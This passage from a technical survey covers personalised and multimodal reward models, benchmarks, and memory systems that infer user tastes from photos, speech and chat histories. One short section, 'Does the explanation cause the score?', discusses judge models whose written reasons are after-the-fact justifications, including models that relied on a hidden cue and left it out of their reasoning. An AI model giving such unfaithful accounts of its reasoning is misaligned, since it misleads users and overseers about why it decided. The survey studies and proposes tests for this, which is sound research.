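PreferThinker loses its advantage over GPT-4o when tested on real users. However, it matches a much larger model, and training raised its accuracy on real choices by 7.7 points.

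### A new rubric for each question

A profile like PreferThinker's stays the same whatever the user asks for, so it has the same problem as fixed user weights when tastes depend on the subject. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for text that writes new criteria for every question. The model reads the question, three of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. It then writes an "evaluation chain", which contains a description of the user relevant to the question, a list of weighted criteria, and a score for each answer.

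In one published example, a user asks for music recommendations and later asks whether people are really responsible for their immoral actions. For the music question, P-GenRM assigns 30 of 100 points to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy and 10 to creativity. For the moral question, it drops creativity and adds "philosophical engagement", worth 15 points.

Training has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 model writes evaluation chains, and P-GenRM learns to imitate a filtered set of them.
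2. GRPO rewards P-GenRM for scoring the chosen answer higher (1 point) and for criteria that cover the user's stated preferences (up to half a point, awarded by a model judge). P-GenRM has to infer those preferences from past choices. Where a user has stated none, a model writes plausible ones.
3. GRPO continues on a growing share of difficult pairs, with the reward for covering stated preferences switched off.

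P-GenRM can also spend more compute on each judgement, which is called test-time scaling. Three choices are compatible with many descriptions of a user, so it writes m separate evaluation chains and averages their scores. It can then borrow from similar people, much as a shop recommends what customers with similar purchases bought. Zhang and colleagues turned the written descriptions of all users into lists of numbers and grouped them around 50 user prototypes, which they adjusted to predict choices better. A user with little feedback joins the nearest prototype, and P-GenRM scores the answers again as each of the n most similar users in that group would. The final score is

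s = (average over the user's own m chains) + (average over n similar users)

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants. They used versions of the datasets that other researchers had filtered for difficult and highly personal choices, so the accuracies are not comparable with those for the unfiltered datasets. All models in the table are built on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard errors are roughly 2 points for Chatbot Arena and 0.5 to 1 point for PRISM.

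| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 as a model judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Shared model with a written persona added | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own chains and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM gains 5.5 points over the shared model on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM, and test-time scaling adds about 3 more on each. With 70 billion parameters, the gains over the shared model are 2.3 and 2.8 points. The fourth row shows that adding a written description to an ordinary reward model doesn't reliably help and may lower accuracy.

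Similar users contribute less than the design suggests. Writing 32 chains for the user alone gave 75.6% and 67.7%, about the same as the best mixture. Relying on eight similar users, with no chains for the user, gave 66.9% and 57.7%, worse than the shared model. Using sixteen similar users was also worse than using eight, presumably because the extra users were less similar and the formula gives the group and the user equal weight regardless of the group's size. The mixture is still useful because it needs 24 chains instead of 32.

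P-GenRM needs three past choices to work well. Versions trained and tested with one, two, three and four choices scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% on Chatbot Arena, so the shared model is better when only one or two choices are available. Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on users with little feedback, using LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions from Stack Exchange forums. Six language models answered the questions, three model judges ranked them against each user's requirements, and the reward models were tested on how closely they reproduced that ranking. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. With only six items to rank, the correlation moves in steps of 0.057. P-GenRM's correlation was one step higher in two subject areas and one step lower in the third, which is too small a difference to show that prototypes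 help new users.

Criteria can change from question to question without depending on the user. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnifiedReward-Flex as a personalised reward model, but the model's only inputs are a prompt and two images or videos. It always judges images on how well they match the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics, and adds criteria to suit the content. For a picture of a child healing a wounded mythical animal, it added "Narrative & Interaction". It predicts general human preferences well, with 73.4% accuracy on GenAI-Bench images and 82.5% on GenAI-Bench videos. But two users who submit the same prompt and pictures get the same verdict, so UnifiedReward-Flex is a shared reward model. *RubricRM* (2026) describes a similar system that writes weighted criteria for each pair of images, also without information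 about the user.

### Does the explanation cause the score?

The reasons a model writes out may not be why it chose an image, because it can settle on the image first and then write scores whose totals favour it. A user who reads that image B won because they like graffiti may therefore be misled. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of model judges, cites experiments in which language models relied on a hidden cue to answer a question and left it out of their written reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues that model judges' reasoning often justifies a biased decision after the fact.

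Xu and colleagues' results suggest that PreferThinker, once trained, hardly needs to write out a user's profile before choosing an image. When it chose directly, without writing any reasoning, its average accuracy across the four groups of simulated users was 93.2%, compared with about 94.5% with reasoning. For real users, the figures were 65.2% and 65.7%. Even so, learning to write profiles may well have taught the model what to look for. Answering directly took only 0.8 seconds, so a developer who just wants the score has little reason to have the model write an explanation.

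In P-GenRM's published example, the criteria for the moral question don't match the analysis that precedes them. According to the analysis, values matter more to this user on ethical topics, but the criteria give values 5 points out of 100, half of what they received for the music question.

A model could write an accurate profile of the user, ignore it when scoring and still do well, so checking whether its verdicts are right won't detect this problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that ordinary text reward models choose the answer a particular user would prefer 70–75% of the time without seeing anything about that user, because personal criteria overlap with what most people want.

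One response is to train on the explanation as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) proposes rewarding a judge only when the verdict is correct and a second model approves the analysis. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that also compares explanations with the same correct verdict and favours the better supported one. Both methods are for shared judges and should discourage careless arguments. But the second model is given only text, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that real reasoning can't be told apart from a justification added later by text alone. It also cites evidence that rewarding a model for its whole written argument can make the argument less faithful, since fluent and confident text scores well. P-GenRM's reward for covering a user's stated preferences carries the same risk, and it adds only about 1 point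 of accuracy.

Changing what the scorer receives is a more dependable remedy. PreferThinker and P-GenRM receive the user's past choices when they score, so they can bypass the descriptions they wrote. PIGReward's scorer receives only the explanations, so any information it has about the user must come from them, although its reasons for each score could still be invented. Developers can test any of these models by replacing one user's description with another's, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting how often the verdict changes.

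### What words miss and what they make possible

People leave out some of what they like about a picture when they describe it. Salehi and colleagues found that participants sometimes preferred details in pictures made for other people that they had not mentioned in their own comments. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PreferThinker handles tastes poorly when they are hard to put into words, and that preferences also depend on what a picture shows and on the user's background. Even existing words are coarse. "Blush pink" covers many shades, and a person may love one and find another sickly. A numerical representation of the image preserves such differences, so a developer could use the written profile for preferences that words capture well and fit a small numerical correction to the user's remaining choices.

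In return, a user can read a written profile and correct a mistake in seconds, whereas a wrong inference stored in user weights persists until enough new choices outweigh it. Suppose the second user in the fox example never disliked pink and rejected two pink pictures only because they were badly drawn. Deleting the entry about pink raises image A's colour score from 1 to 3 and its total from 14 to 16. Image B still wins, but the next pink picture won't lose points for being pink. The correction works only if the score depends on the profile. If the scorer also receives the two rejected pictures, it may infer the same dislike again.

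People's own statements also help predict their choices. Zhang and colleagues gave o3 different information about PRISM participants and measured how often it correctly predicted their choices. Accuracy was 62.4% with no information, 64.0% with a description inferred from past choices, and 64.2% with the participant's own instructions for how an AI should behave. Combining both with participants' ratings of how much qualities such as factual accuracy mattered to them gave 66.2%. The differences are small and the test used only 15% of the data, but the results suggest that an assistant should show users the profile it has inferred and invite them to add to it.

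## Making one reward model work across text, images, audio and video

An assistant that writes, draws and speaks needs a way to score each kind of output. A developer could train a separate reward model for each modality, but a new user makes few choices, and each model would learn from only some of them. A single model could learn from all of them, as long as it can judge each modality and the user's preferences in one modality help predict their preferences in another. Researchers have made good progress on models that judge several modalities, but have hardly studied whether a user's preferences carry over between them.

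### Encoders, scales and unequal data

A multimodal reward model usually has an encoder for each kind of input other than text. The encoder is a network that turns a picture or a sound into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. Developers often freeze the encoders and train only the parts after them. This saves compute, but the model can't reward a quality that the encoder has discarded. For example, an audio encoder built to recognise words may keep little about tone of voice, and then the model can't learn that a user likes calm voices, however many choices the user makes.

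A reward model's accuracy can also depend on which layer of the base model feeds its scoring layer. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and trained only a linear scoring layer. In the 4-billion-parameter version, taking its input from an intermediate layer instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 points.

Scores for different modalities don't automatically share a scale, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the score differences between outputs that somebody has compared. If every pair contains two images or two texts, the scores can't show whether a user would prefer a diagram or a paragraph. To learn that, the developer needs some pairs that compare an image with a text.

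Answers that combine text and a picture are harder still to score. Suppose people choose consistently between texts, so the typical gap between two texts' scores is 3, but their choices between pictures are noisy, so the typical gap is 0.4. If the developer adds the text and picture scores, the text score will nearly always determine which answer ranks higher, even for a user who cares mostly about the pictures. The developer could fix this by collecting choices between complete answers and using them to fit a weight for each modality.

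Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained a shared model, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 examples from image and video datasets. They kept each dataset's rating scale and adjusted the instructions to match, so a 4 on one task doesn't mean the same as a 4 on another. Their data was also uneven, with 36,000 pairs of generated images but only 10,000 of generated videos. When every pair counts equally in the loss, the model mostly fits the modality with the most data.

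### Omni-Reward

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest test so far, with 3,725 test pairs covering nine tasks and five modalities: text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a free-form criterion, such as whether the first verse of a poem vividly describes the cats in a photograph, and the model has to pick the output that better meets the criterion.

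Three of the researchers wrote the criteria and judged the pairs. They discarded 23% of the examples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they disagreed about the winner. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply a criterion people agree on, and does not record any individual's taste.

The training data combined 248,000 general preference pairs gathered for the purpose with 69,000 newly made instruction pairs. For each instruction pair, GPT-4o wrote a criterion favouring one of two existing outputs, and three other models checked it. The reward model is a Bradley-Terry model based on MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images and audio. Its image and audio encoders were frozen during training, and it received the criterion as an instruction. The table gives pairwise accuracy, excluding ties, and every test stated the criterion.

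| What the model judges | Training pairs | Before training | Trained on general pairs only | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74,277 | 74.0% | 62.3% | 85.8% |
| Text answers about an image | 161,302 | 66.1% | 61.4% | 72.8% |
| Text answers about a video | 0 | 71.6% | 74.2% | 79.5% |
| Text answers about a sound | 0 | 69.8% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| Generated images | 70,008 | 58.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
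| Generated videos | 11,795 | 61.2% | 68.9% | 72.8% |
| Generated audio | 0 | 54.8% | 66.2% | 66.4% |
| Generated 3D objects | 0 | 54.9% | 73.9% | 77.7% |
| Edited images | 0 | 48.8% | 58.9% | 65.7% |
| All tasks | 317,382 | 62.2% | 65.9% | 73.7% |

Training on general pairs alone made the model worse at judging text, presumably because it learned to apply one standard regardless of the criterion. Adding the instruction pairs raised accuracy by 5 to 23 points for text outputs, but by at most 7 points for other outputs. It made no real difference for generated images, even though 17,000 of the instruction pairs were about them. The evidence that this model can follow a user's criterion is therefore much stronger for text than for images.

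The ability to judge carries over between related tasks. With no audio in its training data, the model improved by nearly 12 points on generated audio, where an audio version of GPT-4o scored only 53.3%. Training on generated images and videos alone raised accuracy on 3D objects, which the model receives as pictures from several angles, from 54.9% to 77.3%, but cut accuracy on text from 74.0% to 59.8%. Training on text alone cut accuracy on generated videos from 61.2% to 49.8%. A developer who wants one model for all these tasks has to train it on a mixture of data types.

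Jin and colleagues also had six ready-made models judge each pair of outputs, once by comparing the two directly and once by scoring each separately. Averaged over tests with and without ties, accuracy was 62% to 72% with direct comparison and 38% to 53% with separate scores. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since a model that scores in whole numbers will often give both outputs the same score. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

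### Following a criterion and inferring one

In Omni-Reward, the criterion always bears on the pair in question. A user's history consists of choices about other prompts, so a personalised model first has to work out which criterion the user would apply now. If c stands for a possible criterion, then

P(A over B | history) = sum over c of P(c | history) × P(A over B | c)

Omni-Reward tests only how well a model applies a given criterion, not whether it can infer the user's criterion. Suppose a model infers the right criterion 60% of the time and then judges correctly 85% of the time, but is at chance when it infers a wrong one. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 71%. A wrong criterion can also push accuracy below chance if it favours the output that the user would reject.

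*Personalized RewardBench* found that, in text, standard reward models were less accurate when given a raw profile of the user's past interactions than when given no profile.

Models struggle to follow even a stated criterion when it goes against what they would otherwise choose. Jin and colleagues asked models for their preferences without a criterion, then split the test pairs by whether the criterion reversed that preference. Accuracy was 26.3 points lower on the reversed pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users with unusual tastes would run into this problem most often, and they are also the users who most need a personalised reward. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, lists modelling the preferences of diverse users as future work.

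### Scoring the text and ignoring the image

A reward model can learn almost nothing from a photograph it takes as input when a pattern in the answers' wording predicts which one people chose. The model relies on this single-modality shortcut because the pattern is easier to learn than the relation between the words and the picture.

Li, Wen and colleagues tested for these shortcuts by removing the images from three datasets of written answers to questions about pictures. A model trained with images lost only 2.8 points of accuracy on average when tested without them. A model that never saw images did about as well as the full model.

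The cause was visible in one of the datasets, POVID, whose creators had made the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. These details often had nothing to do with the question, so the model could reach 100% by treating irrelevant description as a sign of a bad answer, without checking whether it was true. Differences in length explained little, since text-only models remained accurate after Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths.

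The shortcuts fail on new data. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, but 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. On unfamiliar data, the full model's accuracy averaged 39.5 points lower on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs the text-only model got right.

Their correction trains a text-only model alongside the full one and multiplies the full model's loss on each pair by

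weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + full loss)

Suppose the full model gives the chosen answer a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.69. If the text-only model gives that answer 90%, its loss is 0.11 and the pair gets a weight of 0.13. If the text-only model gives it 20%, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.70. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the wording is misleading and the model has to use the picture. The developer discards the text-only model after training, so scoring takes no more compute than before.

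The correction raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered it on familiar ones by 1.2 points. It also helped when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a test of questions about images, the assistant's answers scored 43.4 without any selection. Selection by a reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset lowered the score to 39.9 with ordinary training, but raised it to 44.5 with the correction.

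The pictures in a user's history usually come with captions, so a personalised model could take another shortcut by inferring the user's taste from the captions and ignoring the pictures. A developer can check for this by replacing the pictures in the history, keeping the captions and the record of choices, and seeing whether the predictions change. When the model compares two generated pictures, they share a caption, so the caption alone can't decide between them. The model may then ignore the caption and reward whichever picture is more attractive.

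Splitting the score into parts makes some of these failures easier to see, because a single number doesn't show whether an answer lost because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly about it. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 21 scoring dimensions, such as object counting and common-sense reasoning. The model chooses and weights three of them based on the image and question, then adds up the answer's weighted scores. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of vision-language judges, was 73.1%, almost the same as the 73.0% for a rival with a single score, so the main benefit is the explanation. The weights don't depend on the user. A developer could add user weights, but only 1.9% of the dimension labels in the training data concern style and quality, so these dimensions would capture little of a person's taste.

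### Equal benchmark scores, different rewards

Li, Fan and colleagues trained their linear scoring layer without human preference labels. They took captions from the web, changed a detail in each, such as turning a red fence blue, and trained the layer to score the original above the altered version.

In one experiment, they ranked the altered captions by how much the change lowered the score from CLIP, a standard model that measures how well a caption matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, a general benchmark. The second head was better at judging which answers contain hallucinations (claims that the image doesn't support), scoring 78.4% to the first head's 72.0%. On reasoning, the first head scored 63.4% and the second 56.8%.

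The explanation is in the mathematics of a linear head. Let d be the difference between the model's internal representations of the better and the worse caption. With a simple penalty γ on large weights and a scaling constant β, the best weights satisfy

w = (β / γ) × average of σ(−β w · d) d

Each pair moves the head's weight vector, w, along the difference between its two captions, and moves it further the more probability the head gives to the wrong order. Heads trained on different comparisons have weight vectors that point in different directions. A benchmark can reveal this only if its own pairs differ along those directions.

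The same is true of a personal reward. Two sets of user weights can predict a user's held-out choices equally well but rank outputs differently when those outputs are unlike any the user has compared.

Li, Fan and colleagues also retrained the head on the assistant's own outputs, using automatic checks to label which were right. When this head chose among 16 captions, the share mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture was 5.1 points lower than for the assistant's ordinary captions. But it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two heads trained on altered captions. A personalised reward model should likewise be trained on users' comparisons of outputs from the assistant they actually use, and tested on those outputs too.

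### Does taste carry over?

No published study seems to have fitted a reward model to one person's choices between images and then tested it on the same person's choices between texts or spoken answers, though a lesser-known one may exist. In a simple version of the experiment, researchers could collect a few dozen choices in each modality from the same people, fit weights to each person's image choices, and use them to predict that person's text choices. They would then repeat the prediction with another person's weights. If those weights predict the choices equally well, the model has learned what people in general like.

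The closest evidence is about groups of raters rather than individual users. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of the same answers presented as text and as audio, with about nine raters for each. Text and audio raters preferred the same answer for 53 of 100 prompts, which is indistinguishable from chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because the comparison counted even tiny differences in average rating, but a separate statistical analysis found that the effect of modality on preferences varied by prompt. If hearing answers instead of reading them can change which one people prefer, developers shouldn't assume that a user's preferences in images predict their preferences in text.

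If a user's taste transfers from one medium to another, some systems could carry it across. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) summarises a user's preferences in text and reuses the summary across domains and language models. *Grounding User Preferences in Shared Multimodal Concepts for Recommendation* (2026) links a user's history to new items through shared concepts, so evidence accumulates across otherwise different items. A summary that mentions simplicity, or a shared concept of simplicity, would connect sparse pictures to plain prose, whether or not the user sees them as related.

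DPPMG, which generates a picture and a text together for a particular user, comes closer to a test. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Discrete Preference Learning for Personalized Multimodal Generation*, 2026) trained it on 598 users' film ratings and 1,921 users' clicks on advertisements.

1. DPPMG builds two networks of users and items, one with the items' images and one with their texts. It describes each user by combining information from the items they liked and from users with similar histories.
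2. It converts each description into four preference tokens. It picks the closest of 96 stored vectors, subtracts it, picks the closest of another 96 to what remains, and so on.
3. Each user gets separate tokens for images and for text, but a joint loss trains both to predict which items the user liked. The image tokens then go into the prompt of an image generator and the text tokens into that of a language model.
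4. Finally, a reward adjusts the tokens. For a picture it is

   reward = similarity to the user's past pictures + γ × similarity between the picture and its text

   and the reward for text has the same form.

On the film data, adding a reward for matching picture and text to DPPMG's personal reward raised the similarity between the two from 19.0 to 21.3. Similarity to the user's past pictures hardly changed (35.7 to 35.6).

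When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained DPPMG on images alone or text alone, its outputs were less personalised. They take this to mean that pictures and text together drive people's choices. The result may also mean that a person's taste in one modality helps predict their taste in the other, but the experiment can't establish that. A high rating for a film doesn't show whether the person liked its poster, its description or neither, and the tokens for images and text are trained on the same ratings. An image may help only because it adds information about what kind of film it is. Personalisation was also measured by similarity to items from the user's past, which isn't the same as preference.

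Thirty people ranked outputs for 50 films. They preferred DPPMG's pictures to those of Pigeon, an earlier system, 62.3% of the time, and its texts to those of the vision-language model Qwen-VL 64.2% of the time. For consistency between picture and text, they favoured DPPMG 68.1% of the time. However, the raters seem to have judged which output somebody with a given history would click on, and people are poor at guessing other users' choices between pictures.

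### A user who likes sparse pictures and long explanations

Suppose a reward model has one dimension for the amount of detail in both pictures and text. A user has chosen the sparser of two pictures 8 times and the longer of two explanations 8 times, and the difference in detail was 1 each time. With a single weight for detail, the two preferences cancel, as they did for the user who wanted muted portraits and vivid pictures of food.

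Separate weights for each modality m solve this:

r_u(c, x) = (G_m + b_u,m) · s(c, x)

G_m is the average user's weight in that modality, and b_u,m is this user's deviation from it. If both averages are 0 and γ = 0.3, as in an earlier example, then after 8 choices in each modality the user's deviations are −1.84 for pictures and +1.84 for text. The model then assigns the user's choice a probability of 86% in either modality.

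The text weight is harder to set before the user has compared any texts. The developer could carry over a share ρ of the user's picture deviation. If the average user slightly prefers longer explanations, with G_text = 0.5, full transfer (ρ = 1) gives a text weight of 0.5 − 1.84 = −1.34, and the model predicts only a 21% chance that this user will choose the longer one. With ρ = 0.2 it predicts 53%, and with no transfer 62%. A developer can estimate ρ for each dimension from users who have made choices in both modalities, by measuring how well their picture deviations predict their text deviations. Without such data, ρ = 0 is the safer choice. Speech also needs its own weight, because listeners can't skim a long explanation the way readers can.

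A written profile should specify which medium each preference applies to. If a user likes sparse pictures and long explanations, a profile that records only "likes simplicity" would lead the assistant to cut the explanations short. A reward for consistency between picture and text could also work against this user. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' example of a mismatch is a picture of minimalist furniture with an elaborate description, which may be what this person wants.

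## Finding preferences in long histories of pictures, speech and conversation

Most people will never compare pairs of outputs for their assistant, so a developer who wants to learn a personal reward model for them has to work from the photos, speech and requests they send it, sometimes over years. This record is large, but it mostly shows what happened in the user's life, not which of two outputs they would prefer.

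### Store, summarise, retrieve, infer

Systems that infer preferences from a user's history usually work in four stages. An example is a user who has sent an assistant hundreds of photos and voice messages and now wants a poster for the kitchen.

1. **Store.** The system saves each message, photo and recording with its date.
2. **Summarise.** A model captions the photos, transcribes the speech and condenses conversations into notes such as "keeps a lot of houseplants".
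3. **Retrieve.** The system searches for the items most relevant to the request. Typically it turns the request and every stored item into lists of numbers and picks the items whose lists are closest to the request's.
4. **Infer.** A model reads these items and concludes what the user would like, perhaps leafy patterns and no slogans. This conclusion can serve as the user information u in a personalised reward model.

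Retrieval is necessary because a user's history soon becomes too long for a model to process at once. According to Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, a person's emails and photos often exceed the million-token limit of its Gemini 3 model by orders of magnitude. But a search for "kitchen poster" may miss a photo of a birthday dinner with six houseplants behind the guests, even though the plants could hint at the user's taste.

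### Preferences that nobody mentions

*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems notice users' preferences, stated or not. Its histories cover 20 synthetic users and contain 648 sessions, 496 images and 2,228 audio clips. In the explicit condition, the user states a preference or makes it the subject of a photo. In the implicit condition, the dialogue never mentions the preference. Instead, an object keeps appearing at the edge of photos about something else, or a sound recurs behind the user's voice. Every implicit preference appears in at least three events.

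Each question has four options. To answer, the system must recall something specific, such as a pet, recognise a long-term pattern, or choose a recommendation. The table shows the average accuracy of two language models across these three tasks. Other models first converted all images and audio into text.

| Memory system | Qwen3.6-35B, explicit | Qwen3.6-35B, implicit | GPT-5.4-mini, explicit | GPT-5.4-mini, implicit |
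|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 30.0% | 25.7% | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| Full history in the context | 76.9% | 38.3% | 72.4% | 37.5% |
| NaiveRAG (plain retrieval) | 72.2% | 33.7% | 70.4% | 38.4% |
| Generative Agents | 49.9% | 29.5% | 56.4% | 37.2% |
| Reflexion | 76.8% | 38.3% | 74.8% | 41.9% |
| MemGPT | 76.9% | 38.5% | 71.1% | 38.1% |
| A-Mem | 67.6% | 32.2% | 74.2% | 41.6% |
| MemoryOS | 32.3% | 22.1% | 34.9% | 30.3% |
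| Only the relevant evidence, stated in words | 85.0% | 80.8% | 83.4% | 78.4% |

The best system scored 41.9% on implicit questions, about 14 points more than the same model with no history. MemoryOS had the smallest gap between explicit and implicit questions, but only because it also did badly on the explicit ones. Retrieval can't be the whole problem, since the models did no better when given the full history. People who read the full captioned histories answered 82.8% of the implicit questions correctly, so the text contained most of the evidence and the models failed to pick it out.

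In a fourth task, the history did not contain the answers to the questions, and the correct option was to say so. With Qwen3.6, the systems averaged 63.2% in the explicit condition and 97.2% in the implicit one. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher implicit score to systems missing the hints altogether, rather than to better judgement.

These synthetic users also make the inference easier than it would be with real users. The pipeline put each object in the background because the user's profile listed a matching preference, so a recurring guitar means that the user likes guitars, whereas in a real flat it might belong to a flatmate.

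### Text notes or original media

Searching text notes takes little compute, but any detail left out of the notes is lost. A speech transcript omits a cat meowing in the background, and a short caption of a selfie omits a food bowl in the corner.

More detailed notes recover some of this. On questions whose evidence included images, replacing brief captions with detailed ones raised Hu and colleagues' implicit accuracy from 26.9% to 46.4%. For audio, describing the speech and background sound separately, instead of using only a transcript, raised it from 40.1% to 51.0%. Detailed captions helped more with recalling things (36.9 points) than with choosing recommendations (8.8 points). They also made systems 16.9 points worse at reporting that the history didn't contain an answer, probably because longer captions include more irrelevant details to base an answer on. With plain retrieval, switching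 from medium to detailed captions increased the text retrieved per question from 1,900 tokens to 7,000.

The alternative is to keep the original media and give them to a multimodal model. This preserves colours, voices and backgrounds, though the model's encoder may still discard them, and the model must then pick out the relevant details. When the system searched text notes and gave the model the matching original media, implicit accuracy rose from 49.2% to 51.4% for Qwen3-Omni but fell from 46.2% to 37.8% for MiniCPM-o-4.5. Direct search of the original media lowered accuracy for both models because it returned many more irrelevant items.

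Even when given exactly the right photos and recordings, Qwen3-Omni answered only 65.8% of implicit questions correctly, compared with 81.5% when it got the same evidence as text. People also overlook background details. Those who went through the full original histories scored 54.2% on implicit questions, far below those who read captions. A caption can draw attention to a background object, such as a food bowl, by listing it.

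One compromise is to read the notes first and open the originals only when necessary. *M3Exam* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that does this, M3Proctor, and tests it on 15 synthetic users' conversations, images and documents. A language model first classifies whether a question depends on an image, a document or a chart, and the search favours items of that kind. M3Proctor then attempts an answer from text alone. If the answer looks unreliable, or the question needs visual evidence that the text doesn't supply, it opens the original. It did this for 26.4% of questions and used 4,591 tokens per question, compared with 26,988 for another multimodal system. The approach suits questions that are obviously about a picture, but is less suited to the kitchen poster because the search relies on captions, which may not mention the houseplants.

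### Remembering a cat and wanting cats in pictures

Anyone can check from a photo that a user photographed a cat on 3 May. The claim that the user wants cats in pictures is a prediction about their future choices, and the photo supports it only weakly because it doesn't show the user choosing a cat over something else. The user might have taken it because they love cats or because a vet asked to see the cat's ear.

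Models are much better at the first kind of statement. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 the relevant evidence in words, it answered 93.8% of implicit recall questions correctly but only 67.3% of implicit recommendation questions.

*To Memories and Beyond* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in real people's archives. Its benchmark, ReaLMem, contains 2,333 photos and 175 videos from seven participants, spanning more than six years. The participants recorded what was happening, how they felt and what each item suggested about their preferences. GPT-4o then turned these records into 2,508 synthetic dialogue sessions.

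ReaLMem has 1,629 questions at three levels. The first level covers facts, and the second covers habits, changes in taste and the reasons for them. At the third level, the system must rank several options in the order the owner would prefer, which is very close to what a personalised reward model does. The score for this level is a rank correlation converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | What it reads | Facts | Habits and tastes | Ranking options |
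|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | Full captioned history | 82.6 | 76.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Full captioned history | 72.5 | 75.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Full captioned history | 72.6 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| EverMemOS with GPT-4.1-mini | Retrieved notes | 69.4 | 72.0 | 56.8 |
| MemOS with GPT-4.1-mini | Retrieved notes | 54.0 | 58.8 | 58.4 |
| Mem0 with GPT-4.1-mini | Retrieved notes | 46.8 | 56.0 | 59.2 |
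| Gemini-3.0-Flash | Photos, videos, dates and places, no dialogue | 57.4 | 62.4 | 61.4 |

Under the usual conversion, a random order scores 50, and a score of 59 means that about 59% of pairs are in the right order. That would be a poor result for models that had read years of a person's history, including that person's comments.

Mem0 answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, yet it ranked options as well as Gemini did with the full history. Better recall alone therefore doesn't seem to improve predictions of what people will choose. Gemini scored 2.2 points higher at ranking options without the dialogue. Zhou and colleagues suggest that years of conversation contain conflicting signals that the model can't weigh up, while photos show the general pattern of a life. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the difference is small and comes from one model and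 seven people.

When Gemini received the original media instead of captions alongside the dialogue, its score on facts fell from 82.6 to 81.0 and its ranking score did not change. This fits CUE-Mem, where captions lost most when the evidence was in the background, because the dialogue in ReaLMem usually explains what matters about a photo.

### One weekend with a cat

Suppose a user takes 40 photos of a friend's cat while looking after it for a weekend, and has photographed the plants on their own balcony on six occasions over the past two years. A system that counts photos will put "loves cats" at the top of the user's profile, and a reward model that uses the profile will favour pictures with cats. When the user asks for a picture of a quiet reading corner, they will get one with a cat on the chair.

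Zhou and colleagues' profiling method, ChronoProfiler, tries to separate habits from passing events. It collects the dates of the evidence for each entry in a user's profile and computes three scores:

support = 1 − e^(−n / τ₁)

duration = 1 − e^(−(last date − first date) / τ₂)

recency = e^(−(today − last date) / τ₃)

Here n is the number of mentions, and the constants τ set how quickly each score changes. The table applies these formulas with invented τ values of 5 mentions for support and 180 days for the other two scores. The cat visited 30 days ago, and the latest plant photo is 60 days old.

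| Profile entry | Support | Duration | Recency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, counted as 40 mentions | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Cats, counted as one occasion | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Plants, six occasions over 720 days | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Duration is enough to put the plants first, but cats still score 0.62 if every photo counts as a separate mention. Counting the weekend once brings this down to 0.35. (ChronoProfiler uses a weighted average that gives more weight to scores that vary more across the user's entries, then rescales the results from 0 to 1.)

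Adding these scores to the profile improved three models' answers about habits and tastes on ReaLMem by 0.3 to 2.7 points. Its effect on ranking options ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6. Information that an interest is long-standing apparently helps a model describe the user more than predict their choices.

Dates also cannot show why somebody did something. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes how Google's assistant might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume that they love golf, when they are there because they love their son. Golf would score highly on support, duration and recency. The user can correct the assistant, or the assistant can ask. Having the user choose between the reading corner with a cat and without one would give the developer a preference pair, which is better evidence than another hundred photos.

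### PersonaVLM

Nie, Fu and colleagues, in *PersonaVLM*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, built an assistant that manages its own long-term memory of text and images. It stores four kinds of memory:

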